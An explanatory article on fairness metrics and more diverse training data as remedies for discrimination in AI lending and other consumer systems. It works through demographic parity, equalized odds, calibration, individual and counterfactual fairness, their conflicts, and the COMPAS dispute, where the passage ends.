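# Fairness metrics and diverse training data as remedies for discrimination in consumer AI

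## Discrimination in consumer AI and the two proposed remedies

Companies use machine learning to assess loan applications, choose which adverts people see, recognise speech and unlock phones by face. These systems can serve some groups worse than others. A lender's model may turn down creditworthy Black applicants more often than creditworthy white ones, and a voice assistant may mishear one accent more than another. Engineers and regulators usually propose one of two remedies. One is to measure the gap with a fairness metric, a statistic that compares groups, and constrain the system until the gap closes. The other is to train the system on data that represent more kinds of people.

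### From application to decision

Someone applies online for a personal loan. The lender has records of past borrowers. Each record contains features, such as income, debts and years of credit history. It also contains a label, the outcome the lender wants to predict, which here is whether the borrower repaid. A training algorithm searches the records for patterns that link features to labels, and produces a model. The model uses the new applicant's features to compute a score, ideally the probability that a person with those features will repay. The lender approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold.

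The textbook chapter *Classification* explains that the best threshold depends on the relative costs of the two kinds of mistake. If lending to a defaulter costs as much as turning away a good customer, the lender should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above 0.5. If lending to a defaulter costs four times as much, the threshold rises to 0.8.

A protected attribute is a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which discrimination is forbidden or suspect. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome is actually true, here the share who would repay. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 800 of them would repay, and the lender approves 740. Statisticians sort the results into four cells, the confusion matrix:

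| | Would repay (800) | Would default (200) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (740) | 680 true positives | 60 false positives |
| Refused (260) | 120 false negatives | 140 true negatives |

The selection rate, the share of applicants who get the loan, is 74%. The true positive rate (TPR), the share of good borrowers whom the lender approves, is 680 of 800, or 85%. The false positive rate (FPR), the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves, is 60 of 200, or 30%. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of approved applicants who repay, is 680 of 740, or about 92%. A good borrower cares most about the TPR, while the lender's profits depend heavily on the PPV. A fairness metric compares one or more of these rates across groups.

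Many credit models predict default instead of repayment, so a "positive" is a borrower who defaults, and a false positive is someone the lender refused who would have repaid. *Classification* warns that this reversal often causes confusion. In the loan example here, a positive is someone who would repay.

A real lender cannot fill in the bottom row of the table because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) points out that lenders can observe default only among the borrowers they have selected. A lender can therefore calculate its selection rate and PPV from its own records, but it has to estimate the TPR and FPR.

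Researchers have found partial ways around this. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) checked whether people who failed to get a US mortgage later defaulted on other debts, such as car loans. They also observed borrowers who would normally have narrowly missed approval but got loans because banks lend more freely just before certain regulatory examinations.

### Where the gaps enter

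In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) traced bias to successive stages of building and using a model, and later writers have added to the list. Four sources matter most for judging the two remedies: too few examples of a group, label bias, proxies and the conditions of use.

A model tends to work best for the people who are most common in its training data. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (2024) gives the example of a smile detector whose developers trained it on too few Asian faces. If the test images have the same imbalance, the problem is easy to miss. When a group supplies 2% of the test images, a detector that fails on a third of that group's images loses less than one percentage point of overall accuracy.

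Credit data often lacks information about each person, which is a different problem from including too few people. Blattner and Nelson linked credit records for 50 million US consumers to property and demographic data. They found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen good borrower above a randomly chosen bad one. Neither fitting a separate model for each group nor giving the disadvantaged groups more weight in training narrowed the gap much. Much of the problem was "thin" credit files, which cover few loans or few years. Differences in the files' contents explained roughly half of the gap in predictive power.

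Blattner and Nelson then simulated a mortgage market in which scores were equally precise for everyone, and the gap in approval rates shrank by about half. This estimate comes from a model that holds the rest of the market fixed, and no lender has tested it in practice. Still, it suggests that adding more minority borrowers with equally sparse credit files would do little to narrow the gap, but adding rent or utility payments to each file might help more if those payments predict repayment.

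Label bias is error in the recorded outcomes that differs by group. The best-known case comes from health care, where an algorithm used patients' medical costs as a proxy for their medical needs. The cost records were accurate, but less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how ill the Black patients were. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that standard validation cannot catch this problem because it tests whether a model predicts the proxy, not whether the proxy measures what matters. A lender could create the same problem by giving some customers extra time to pay while immediately recording others as defaulters.

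Label bias differs from a real gap in base rates. One group may default more often because past discrimination left it with less wealth to draw on in a bad month. The labels are then correct, and a more accurate model will not remove the difference. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* describes work by Fuster and colleagues (2022) on the mortgage market, in which machine learning improved prediction and expanded credit overall but could widen the gap in interest rates between racial groups.

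Proxies are features that carry information about a protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written by an employee of the online lender Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples. Credit history length is an awkward case because it helps predict repayment but also tracks age.

Conditions of use can create disparities that did not exist in the laboratory. Engineers in India designed fingerprint checks under controlled conditions, and ration shops then used them on labourers whose work had worn down their fingerprints. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a second failure, in which the operator treats the machine's rejection as final.

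The two remedies reach these four sources unevenly:

| Source of the gap | Could more diverse training data reach it? | Could a fairness metric detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Yes, if the new records hold enough information about each person | Yes, if the test set includes enough of the group |
| Label bias | No, if the new records carry the same skewed label | Not through TPR, FPR or PPV, which all treat the label as the truth |
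| Proxies | Rarely, since a larger sample usually keeps the same correlation | It can show a gap in results, but not which feature caused it |
| Conditions of use | Only if the data come from those conditions | Only if someone measures the system in use |

Comparing selection rates across groups does not require labels, so it can reveal a gap even where the labels are skewed, but it cannot show whether the gap comes from error or from a real difference in base rates.

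Metrics can also mislead, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) explains. In a small group, such as older women of one ethnicity, chance alone can produce a large apparent gap. A model can also favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that selection rates match even though the model treats the groups differently.

### Who gets the loan and whose voice is understood

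Lending involves allocation, because a company provides something people want to some of them and not to others. In speech recognition, the issue is quality of service. Everyone may use the product, but it works better for some people than for others.

The distinction affects how hard the problem is. In lending, people disagree about what a fair result would be when base rates differ, and a lender with a fixed budget can approve more of one group only by approving fewer of another. In speech recognition, there is little dispute that the system should write down what the speaker said, and understanding a Scottish speaker better need not make it understand a Californian worse. More diverse data therefore looks more promising for quality of service, at least in principle. In practice the two kinds overlap, since a fingerprint reader that works badly can keep the labourer at the ration shop from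 getting food.

### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

US law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (a neutral practice that burdens one group without sufficient justification). The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where an employer required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was closely related to the jobs. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) describes the three steps of a disparate-impact claim in employment. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with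 business necessity. If the employer does so, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses an equally effective alternative that would do less harm.

The four-fifths rule is a rough screen for the first of those steps. Under the hiring guidelines of the US employment-discrimination agency, the EEOC (2024), a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the practice fails the screen. A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people. Lenders calculate a similar figure, the adverse impact ratio. However, the US consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, removed disparate impact from its credit rules in April 2026, according to its *12 CFR Part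 1002* page.

### Why deleting the protected attribute fails

An obvious response is for the lender to hide race and sex from the model, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness. This rules out the crudest disparate treatment but does not remove discrimination, because the model can infer race and sex from other features.

Each of those features can be a very weak clue. *Classification* gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One such clue is nearly useless, but a browsing history contains hundreds. Suppose two groups of equal size differ on each feature by a fifth of a standard deviation, and that the features are independent. One feature identifies a person's group correctly about 54% of the time, and a hundred together do so about 84% of the time. If the protected attribute would have helped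 to predict the label, a model trained for accuracy will use these features as a substitute, and it can behave almost exactly as it did before the deletion.

Deleting the proxies as well is hard because someone has to decide which features count as proxies. Sharma notes that average measures such as correlation can miss a feature that identifies only some members of a group, such as a box that a few members tick and nobody else does. The proposed test instead looks for the range of a feature's values in which group members are most concentrated.

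Even then, a single cut-off treats groups unequally. Suppose a feature counts as a proxy only when some range of its values consists of at least 95% group members. For a group that makes up half the population, those values must be 19 times as common among members as among everyone else. For a group that makes up 3%, they must be about 614 times as common, so the test would almost never flag a proxy for a small minority. Sharma proposes requiring the same strength of evidence for every group and letting the cut-off vary. Removing every flagged feature would still reduce accuracy, since many proxies also predict repayment.

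Blindness also makes discrimination harder to measure, because a lender that does not know its applicants' race cannot directly compare approval rates by race. Lenders usually estimate race, often from surname and address, and errors in the estimates carry over into any fairness metric based on them.

### The two remedies

Engineers can enforce a fairness metric at three points. The first is before training, when they can change the data, for instance by giving some records more weight or by altering a proxy. Sharma's method uses each applicant's other features to calculate a correction and adds it to the proxy's value. The lending model receives the corrected value instead of the original.

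Developers can also change the training so that the algorithm minimises prediction error plus a penalty for the gap between groups. In one version, adversarial debiasing, a second model predicts each person's group from the first model's output, and training penalises the first model whenever that prediction is correct.

Developers can also adjust the model's outputs without changing the model, typically by setting a different threshold for each group. This is the simplest method to apply to a finished product, but it carries the most legal risk because it holds people to different standards based on a protected attribute. It also requires the lender to know or estimate each applicant's group when making the decision, whereas the other two methods can use that information only during training.

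Making training data more diverse means collecting new data, such as more faces, accents or borrowers, or more facts about each borrower. Developers often aim for a balanced dataset, with equal numbers of people or images from each listed group. Reweighting can imitate this balance by making existing records count for more, but a dataset with fifty recordings of a dialect still has only fifty afterward.

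Whether either remedy works is partly a mathematical question. Proofs can show which fairness metrics no system can satisfy at once, whatever its data, but not how large the conflict is in a particular product. Controlled experiments can show cause and effect because they change one thing, such as the training set or the penalty, but they usually use public datasets rather than products on sale. Tests of products on sale measure the service customers actually get. Outsiders who run these tests can see a gap shrink from one year to the next but can seldom tell why. Company records can explain the change, but companies choose much of what they publish. Surveys and interviews can show whether users notice unequal service, what the public considers fair and what developers do under deadline, but they are poor evidence of error rates.

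## The main fairness metrics and the moral case for each

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 600 applicants would repay a loan, compared with 300 in group B. In both groups, the lender approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 300 |
| Would default | 400 | 700 |
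| Good borrowers approved | 480 | 240 |
| Defaulters approved | 80 | 140 |
| Total approved | 560 | 380 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 56% | 38% |
| Positive predictive value | 85.7% | 63.2% |

A good borrower has the same chance of a loan in both groups. Yet group B gets far fewer loans, and an approved borrower from group B is more than twice as likely to default. Whether the lender is fair depends on which of these facts matters morally, and each fairness metric is based on a different one. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three popular criteria conflict except in special cases, so the lender usually cannot satisfy them all.

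In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the lender approves the applicant, Y = 1 means the applicant would repay, and G is the applicant's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability of approval for someone in group A.

### Demographic parity

Demographic parity means equal selection rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The lender fails, with rates of 56% and 38%. Their ratio, 0.68, also fails the four-fifths rule. The moral idea is that when a company hands out something valuable, the people who get it should resemble the people who applied. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes this motivation but adds that scholars widely reject the criterion because it ignores differences in base rates.

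With perfect foresight, the lender would approve exactly the 600 good borrowers in group A and the 300 in group B. The ratio would drop to 0.5, so a lender that made no mistakes would score worse on this metric than one that makes many. If the lender instead raised group B to 560 approvals, at least 260 of those loans would go to people who would default. If it cut group A to 380, it would turn away at least 220 good borrowers without helping group B.

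Defenders of demographic parity can answer that this objection takes the base rates for granted, although past discrimination or skewed repayment records may have lowered group B's rate. Demographic parity is the only group metric here that does not use Y. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues more broadly that most definitions of fairness encode the interests of the decision-maker, such as profit. In this case, the lender cares about repayment. Kasy wants researchers to study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare. This gives a reason to look beyond repayment, but does not quite justify demographic parity, since equal numbers of loans need not leave two groups equally well off.

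A lender's model can also select groups at equal rates while treating them differently, and Ferrara proposes a check for this. For each applicant, an auditor calculates how much each feature raised or lowered the score, then trains a second model to predict the applicant's group from those contributions. If the predictions beat chance, the lender's model treats the groups differently despite the equal selection rates.

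The four-fifths rule shares these problems and has others. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that the rule is not a legal test for discrimination, and that it flags some practices that need no further scrutiny and misses others that do.

### Equal opportunity and equalized odds

Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates:

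P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds equal false positive rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro named equalized odds and equal opportunity in 2016. The lender satisfies both. The moral case for them is that people who would behave the same way should have the same chance of approval. Someone in group B who would repay should not be refused a loan because other people in group B would default.

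Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) note in *Fairness Metrics* that equal opportunity is less demanding than equalized odds. In the lender example, suppose the lender still approved 80% of good borrowers in both groups, but also approved 20% of group A's defaulters and 60% of group B's. Equal opportunity would hold, yet 420 people in group B would take on loans they could not repay, compared with 80 in group A. Equalized odds would not hold, because it also requires the lender to approve defaulters at the same rate in both groups.

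Whether a false positive hurts the borrower depends on the product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a score that predicts reoffending, where a false positive is a serious harm if it leads to jail but may be a benefit if it leads to extra support services. The same mistake can also harm one group more than another. When a bank wrongly refuses a loan, one applicant may have a wealthy parent to turn to, while another may have only a payday lender. The philosopher Robert Long argues that in such cases fairness can require a different threshold for each group.

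The main objection to equalized odds is that error rates depend on how many people in a group are easy to judge. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group, everyone has either a 95% or a 5% chance, so the lender rarely makes a mistake. In the other, everyone has between a 40% and a 60% chance, so the lender makes many. The lender applies the same threshold to both groups, but their error rates differ. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality, because error rates include people far from the threshold, while only the borderline cases show where the threshold is.

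The reply is that a group may be hard to judge because it is disadvantaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes David Gray Grant's defense of equalized odds, which argues that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict success, so those who would repay a loan have trouble showing it. Grant calls this evidentiary unfairness. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that a model is unfair if it predicts less accurately for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening everyone else.

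Blattner and Nelson's finding about thin credit files fits both arguments. If group B's members bunch in the middle because the lender knows little about them, the lender can reduce the bunching by finding out more. But the reply is weaker where the lender already knows everything useful and one group's prospects really are more uncertain.

### Predictive parity and calibration within groups

Predictive parity means equal positive predictive values:

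P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The lender fails this test because 85.7% of approved applicants in group A repay, compared with 63.2% in group B. The moral claim is that a decision should provide the same evidence about everyone who receives it. The gap also matters financially. If defaults are costly enough that the lender needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even, its approvals in group A are profitable overall, and those in group B lose money.

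The best-known dispute about this metric concerned COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news site ProPublica objected to the score's unequal error rates, reporting that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that owned COMPAS, defended it by citing predictive parity: Black and white defendants with the same score, it said, were equally likely to reoffend.

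One problem with predictive parity as a target is that the lender can reach it by making worse decisions. To raise group B to 85.7% while still approving 240 good borrowers, it would have to cut the defaulters it approves there from 140 to 40, which would take much better information. To lower group A to 63.2%, it would only have to approve 200 more of group A's defaulters, which would help nobody in group B. A defender could reply that predictive parity tests whether predictions are equally trustworthy, and that no sensible lender would pass the test this way. That is a reasonable reply, but it means that a regulator could not rely on the metric alone.

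Calibration within groups applies a similar idea to every score S, instead of to everyone above the threshold at once:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

Calibration requires that, in each group, 70% of the people who get a score of 0.7 for a loan, for example, go on to repay it. The moral case for this is that a score should have the same evidential value whatever a person's group. Hedden argues that otherwise anyone using the scores would have to interpret the same score differently for different groups, which looks like treating people differently because of their group.

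Suppose the lender knows only whether an applicant's credit report is favourable or unfavourable, and approves everyone with a favourable report. Across both groups, 720 of the 940 people with favourable reports would repay, so a lender that ignored group membership would give each of them a score of 0.77. People with unfavourable reports would get 0.17. These scores are right on average, but too low for group A and too high for group B.

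A lender that took group membership into account would score favourable reports 0.86 in group A and 0.63 in group B, and unfavourable ones 0.27 and 0.10. The scores would then be calibrated within groups. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender would approve the same people as before, so its decisions would still satisfy equalized odds and fail predictive parity. But good borrowers would have an average score of 0.52 in group B, compared with 0.74 in group A, which would matter if the lender also used the score to set interest rates.

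Calibration within groups can therefore conflict with hiding the protected attribute from the model. Hedden recognises this and would rather let the model use the attribute than give up calibration, though better information can sometimes make the choice unnecessary.

The lender could also grossly neglect group B and still satisfy calibration. It could stop reading the group's credit reports and give all 1,000 members a score of 0.30. Since 30% of them would repay, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, and a threshold of 0.5 would shut out all 300 good borrowers. Hedden replies that calibration may be necessary for fairness but is probably not sufficient.

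Requiring calibration within groups may also change little about what a company would do anyway. In *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt proved that in many settings ordinary training for accuracy produces calibration within groups. They also proved that as the resulting score approaches the best possible one, it violates equalized odds and demographic parity more strongly.

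### Individual fairness needs a measure of similarity

The group metrics all compare averages, which can hide arbitrary treatment. The lender could choose its 240 good borrowers from group B by lottery without changing any figure in the table.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different kind of criterion in 2012. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, describes it as an attempt to say formally what it means to treat an individual, as opposed to a group, fairly. The moral claim is the old one that like cases deserve like treatment. For any two applicants i and j,

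D(ŷᵢ, ŷⱼ) ≤ L × d(i, j)

Here d measures how different the two applicants are in the ways that matter, D measures how different their predictions are, and L is a constant that sets how strict the rule is. If two applicants are 0.05 apart and L is 2, their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.10. A sharp threshold breaks the rule, since an applicant just above it has a 100% chance of approval and a nearly identical one just below it has none. The lender would have to apply the rule to scores instead of approvals, or decide borderline cases partly at random.

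Someone still has to choose d. Suppose two applicants earn $40,000 each and have the same debts, but one has $30,000 in savings, a gift from wealthy parents. If d includes savings, the lender may treat the two differently. If past discrimination left group B with less inherited wealth, the lender's decisions will then pass on that disadvantage and still count as fair. If d leaves savings out, the lender must ignore information that probably helps predict repayment.

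Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) report in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* that individual fairness has been less common in practice than group metrics because it is difficult to choose a measure of similarity. Researchers have tried to learn a measure from data, but records of past decisions can carry past prejudices into it. A better reply to the difficulty is that lenders already judge which applicants are similar when they decide which features to use, and individual fairness would force them to write that judgement down where others could dispute it.

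In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) doubts that even a good measure would be enough. Such a measure could capture the idea that people deserve rational treatment, but not the concern with treating people as equals.

Individual fairness can also conflict with demographic parity. To give both groups the same selection rate, the lender would typically set a lower threshold for group B. Two people with the same file could then get different decisions because they belong to different groups. As Benítez-Peña and colleagues explain, if a finished model's predictions depend on group membership, any later adjustment that removes this dependence must also use group membership.

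### Counterfactual fairness needs a causal model

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017. A decision is fair to an applicant in group B if it would have been the same had that person belonged to group A:

P(Ŷ_{G←A} = 1 | X = x, G = B) = P(Ŷ_{G←B} = 1 | X = x, G = B)

X stands for the applicant's features. Ŷ_{G←A} is the decision the applicant would have received as a member of group A, with everything that group membership affects changed accordingly. The moral claim is that nobody should do worse because of their group, even indirectly. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, in *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, pair the criterion with substantive equality of opportunity. On that view, applicants must be judged on their merits, and everyone must have had a sufficient chance to acquire those merits.

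An applicant from group B earns $35,000 and applies to a lender that approves anyone who earns at least $38,000. An analyst has a causal model in which pay discrimination costs members of group B $5,000 a year. The analyst first uses the applicant's file to estimate individual characteristics, such as skill and experience. The analyst then holds those fixed, switches the group to A and calculates the new income, which is $40,000. The lender would approve someone with that income, so the refusal was unfair.

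A second analyst believes the income gap comes entirely from differences in age. In this analyst's model, switching the group leaves the income at $35,000 and the decision unchanged, so the refusal was fair. Both analysts are judging the same applicant, rule and decision, and more lending records might not settle their disagreement, because different causal models can fit the same data.

Some researchers use a simpler version that avoids the causal model. Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe it as flipping the protected attribute while holding every other feature fixed. Tests that swap the name on a résumé work in a similar way. The simpler version is much easier to check but much weaker, because a model that doesn't take the protected attribute as an input passes automatically, however many proxies it uses.

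A deeper objection is that the counterfactual question may not make sense. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann, whose argument is set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hold that social categories are partly made up of what analysts treat as their effects. Suppose a hiring model is not given anyone's sex but learns to favour mathematics graduates. If part of being a man in a given society is being steered towards mathematics, the model is still partly selecting by sex. On this view, an analyst also cannot change a person's sex and keep the rest of the person fixed. Naftali Weinberger replies that causal analysis still works if it focuses on the signals of race or sex that a decision-maker perceives. This seems right for a name on an application, but it is less clear that it works for full counterfactual fairness, which also has to trace how group membership shaped the applicant's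 life.

Even with an agreed causal model, counterfactual fairness can conflict with other fairness metrics. Beigang (2023), in *Yet another impossibility theorem in algorithmic fairness*, argues that in some realistic circumstances any predictor that satisfies counterfactual fairness will violate both equalized odds and predictive parity.

### What to believe and what to do

Hellman argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were answering different questions, because predictive parity concerns what to believe about a person and error rates bear on how to treat them.

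The article uses two examples to separate what a person believes from what they should do. Leslie finds a bat in the house where her baby sleeps. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends the injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In the second example, a juror who is 75% sure that John punched Bill should find John liable in a civil case but should not convict him of a crime. The juror's belief is the same in both trials, but the right verdict differs because a mistake is more serious in a criminal trial.

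Unequal accuracy alone does not show whether a test is unfair. Suppose an exam measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's. Whether men have a complaint depends on whether its mistakes give them higher or lower marks than they deserve.

Hellman prefers to compare the ratio of false positive rate to false negative rate across groups, and calls equality in this ratio "error ratio parity." The ratio reflects how a decision-maker weighs the two kinds of mistake. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist. Criminal courts do the reverse, following the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applying Blackstone's standard to white defendants and a looser one to Black defendants would plainly be unfair.

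The ratio is only indirect evidence of such a double standard, as the article later acknowledges. Blackstone's ten to one describes how to treat people against whom the evidence is equally strong, whereas a table of error rates combines everyone the algorithm scored. If one group has a higher base rate, a larger share of its members will score as high risk, both correctly and incorrectly, even under the same standard.

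Hellman still thinks a difference in the ratio matters, for two reasons. First, it justifies checking the data more carefully. Arrest records, for example, reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. Second, even accurate data may record an earlier wrong. If Black defendants left school early because their schools were bad, and leaving early predicts reoffending, a score that uses education makes one injustice a reason for another. Hellman calls this compounding injustice.

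The lender example exposes a gap in this argument. The false positive rate and the false negative rate are both 20% in both groups, so the ratio is 1 in each and error ratio parity holds. But if group B's low base rate comes from past discrimination, the lender may still be compounding an injustice, and the metric would not detect it. The result also depends on comparing rates instead of numbers of people. The lender wrongly approves 80 people and wrongly refuses 120 in group A, while in group B it wrongly approves 140 and wrongly refuses 60. The lender would therefore fail a related criterion from the criminologist Richard Berk and colleagues, which uses the ratio of these numbers.

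### People, coins and rooms

Hedden instead starts with a predictor that is obviously fair and checks which criteria it violates. Any criterion it violates cannot be necessary for fairness.

The example uses coins with different chances of landing heads, each labeled with its exact chance. Each person gets a coin at random and then goes into one of two rooms at random. The predictor uses the number on each person's coin as the score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5 and tails if it is below.

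Nothing about this seems unfair. The predictor ignores the rooms. The label is clearly the right basis for its predictions, and it is not a proxy for the room, because people were assigned to rooms at random. No other predictor could be expected to do as well.

Now put 20 people in each room. In room 1, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room 2, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. Room 1 then has 9 heads from the first set of coins and 1 from the second. Room 2 has 6 and 4. Both rooms have 10 heads, so the base rates are equal. Even so, the predictor violates ten criteria at once:

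| What the criterion compares | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share of tails predictions that are right | 87.5% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
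| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The reason is again infra-marginality. The coins in room 1 are easier to predict, so the predictor makes fewer mistakes there. Only calibration within groups holds, because three quarters of the coins labelled 0.75 land heads in every room.

Hedden allows that violating one of the ten criteria may still be evidence that something is wrong, for example that a model relies on proxies. The argument is also only about predictions, and a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision. In that case it may be better to leave the prediction alone and change something else. A city worried about the effect of congestion charges on poor drivers can keep the charges and cut those drivers' taxes. Likewise, a lender could keep its scores accurate and set a lower threshold for a disadvantaged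 group, or a government could address the gap in wealth. If nobody can or will do these things, changing the algorithm may be the best remaining option.

Neither Hedden nor Hellman thinks that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves, though both accept that they can be evidence of unfairness. They disagree about calibration, which Hellman regards mainly as a guide to belief. They also differ in emphasis when an accurate score perpetuates an old injustice. Hellman sees this as a reason to hesitate before using the data, whereas Hedden would often blame the surrounding society or the way people use the score.

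### Replies to the coin argument

Although rooms differ from races, Hedden's coin example can still refute the claim that some criterion is necessary for fairness everywhere, because such a claim fails if there is even one counterexample, however artificial. Hedden concedes that nobody has been oppressed for sitting in room 2, and that the room has no effect on the coin. Lazar and Stone, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, make the narrower argument that reasons to care about unequal accuracy can arise from a particular group's history. If they are right, equal error rates could matter for race even though they do not matter for rooms, and the coin example would not count against their view.

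*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) focuses on where the probabilities come from. A coin's label describes that coin alone, and anyone could check it by tossing the coin a thousand times. Nobody can rerun a person's life to see how often they die of cancer before 60. Statisticians instead follow 1,000 people aged 50 for ten years, count the cancer deaths and give similar people the resulting figure. Lenders do much the same, so this lender's score of 0.63 for someone in group B is based on what other people in group B did.

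Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally because people have a right to be treated as individuals, though other considerations can outweigh that right. Judging someone by other people's records is in tension with this right, so fairness may require extra safeguards, possibly including equalized odds. The coin example cannot rule this out because it doesn't involve judging anyone by other people's records.

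Hedden has a partial answer in a second version of the case, where any real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, can replace the coins. Each person's score equals their true probability of that behaviour, and people are assigned to the rooms at random. The algorithm can still violate the ten criteria, even though nobody suffers because of their room. However, this version assumes that the true probabilities are known. In practice, as Viganò and colleagues point out, one person's history is usually too short to reveal theirs, so a lender has to estimate it from other people's records. They think this practice may call for extra safeguards.

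Other critics challenge the one remaining criterion, calibration. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, points out that everyone belongs to many groups at once. In one of the paper's examples, an algorithm gives Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, a risk score of 8. Among people with that score, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of white people, 80% of Black people and 80% of each age group. But it occurs for 92.5% of men, 67.5% of women and 70% of white women aged 20. Knowing that the algorithm is calibrated by race and by age is therefore not enough to know what an 8 means for Emily. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

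Checking more groups and combinations of groups helps, but only a perfect predictor is calibrated for all of them. Hu concludes that calibration cannot guarantee that a score means the same thing for any two people. In the example, scores do mean the same on average for Black people and white people as groups, but defending calibration on that basis gives up much of its appeal, which was that a judge or lender could take each person's score at face value.

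Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people do not consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that there is no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. This counts against calibration only if our ordinary judgements about hiring are sound, and they may be lax.

Benjamin Eva proposes a weaker requirement called base rate tracking, under which differences between groups' average scores should match the differences between their base rates. The lender's base rates are 0.6 and 0.3, so its average scores should be 0.3 apart. The scores that ignore group membership fail because they average 0.50 in group A and 0.40 in group B. Eva finds it intuitively unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers airport screening as a counterexample. Everyone's bags are scanned,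 although some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and most people consider this fair. Base rate tracking also doesn't remove the need to choose between metrics. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) proves that it also conflicts with equalized odds in all but trivial cases.

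## Why the metrics conflict

The proofs that fairness metrics conflict came out of a dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS, a criminal risk score that runs from 1 to 10. ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that the score was right about equally often for both races, 59% of the time for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. But the false positive rate was nearly twice as high for Black defendants, and Black defendants who reoffended were only about half as likely as white defendants who reoffended to get a low-risk label.

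Northpointe, now called equivant, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong statistics. The company's *Response to ProPublica* maintained that the score was equally accurate for both races. Northpointe also complained that ProPublica had counted medium scores as high risk, but ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reported an even wider gap in false positive rates with Northpointe's preferred cut-off. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

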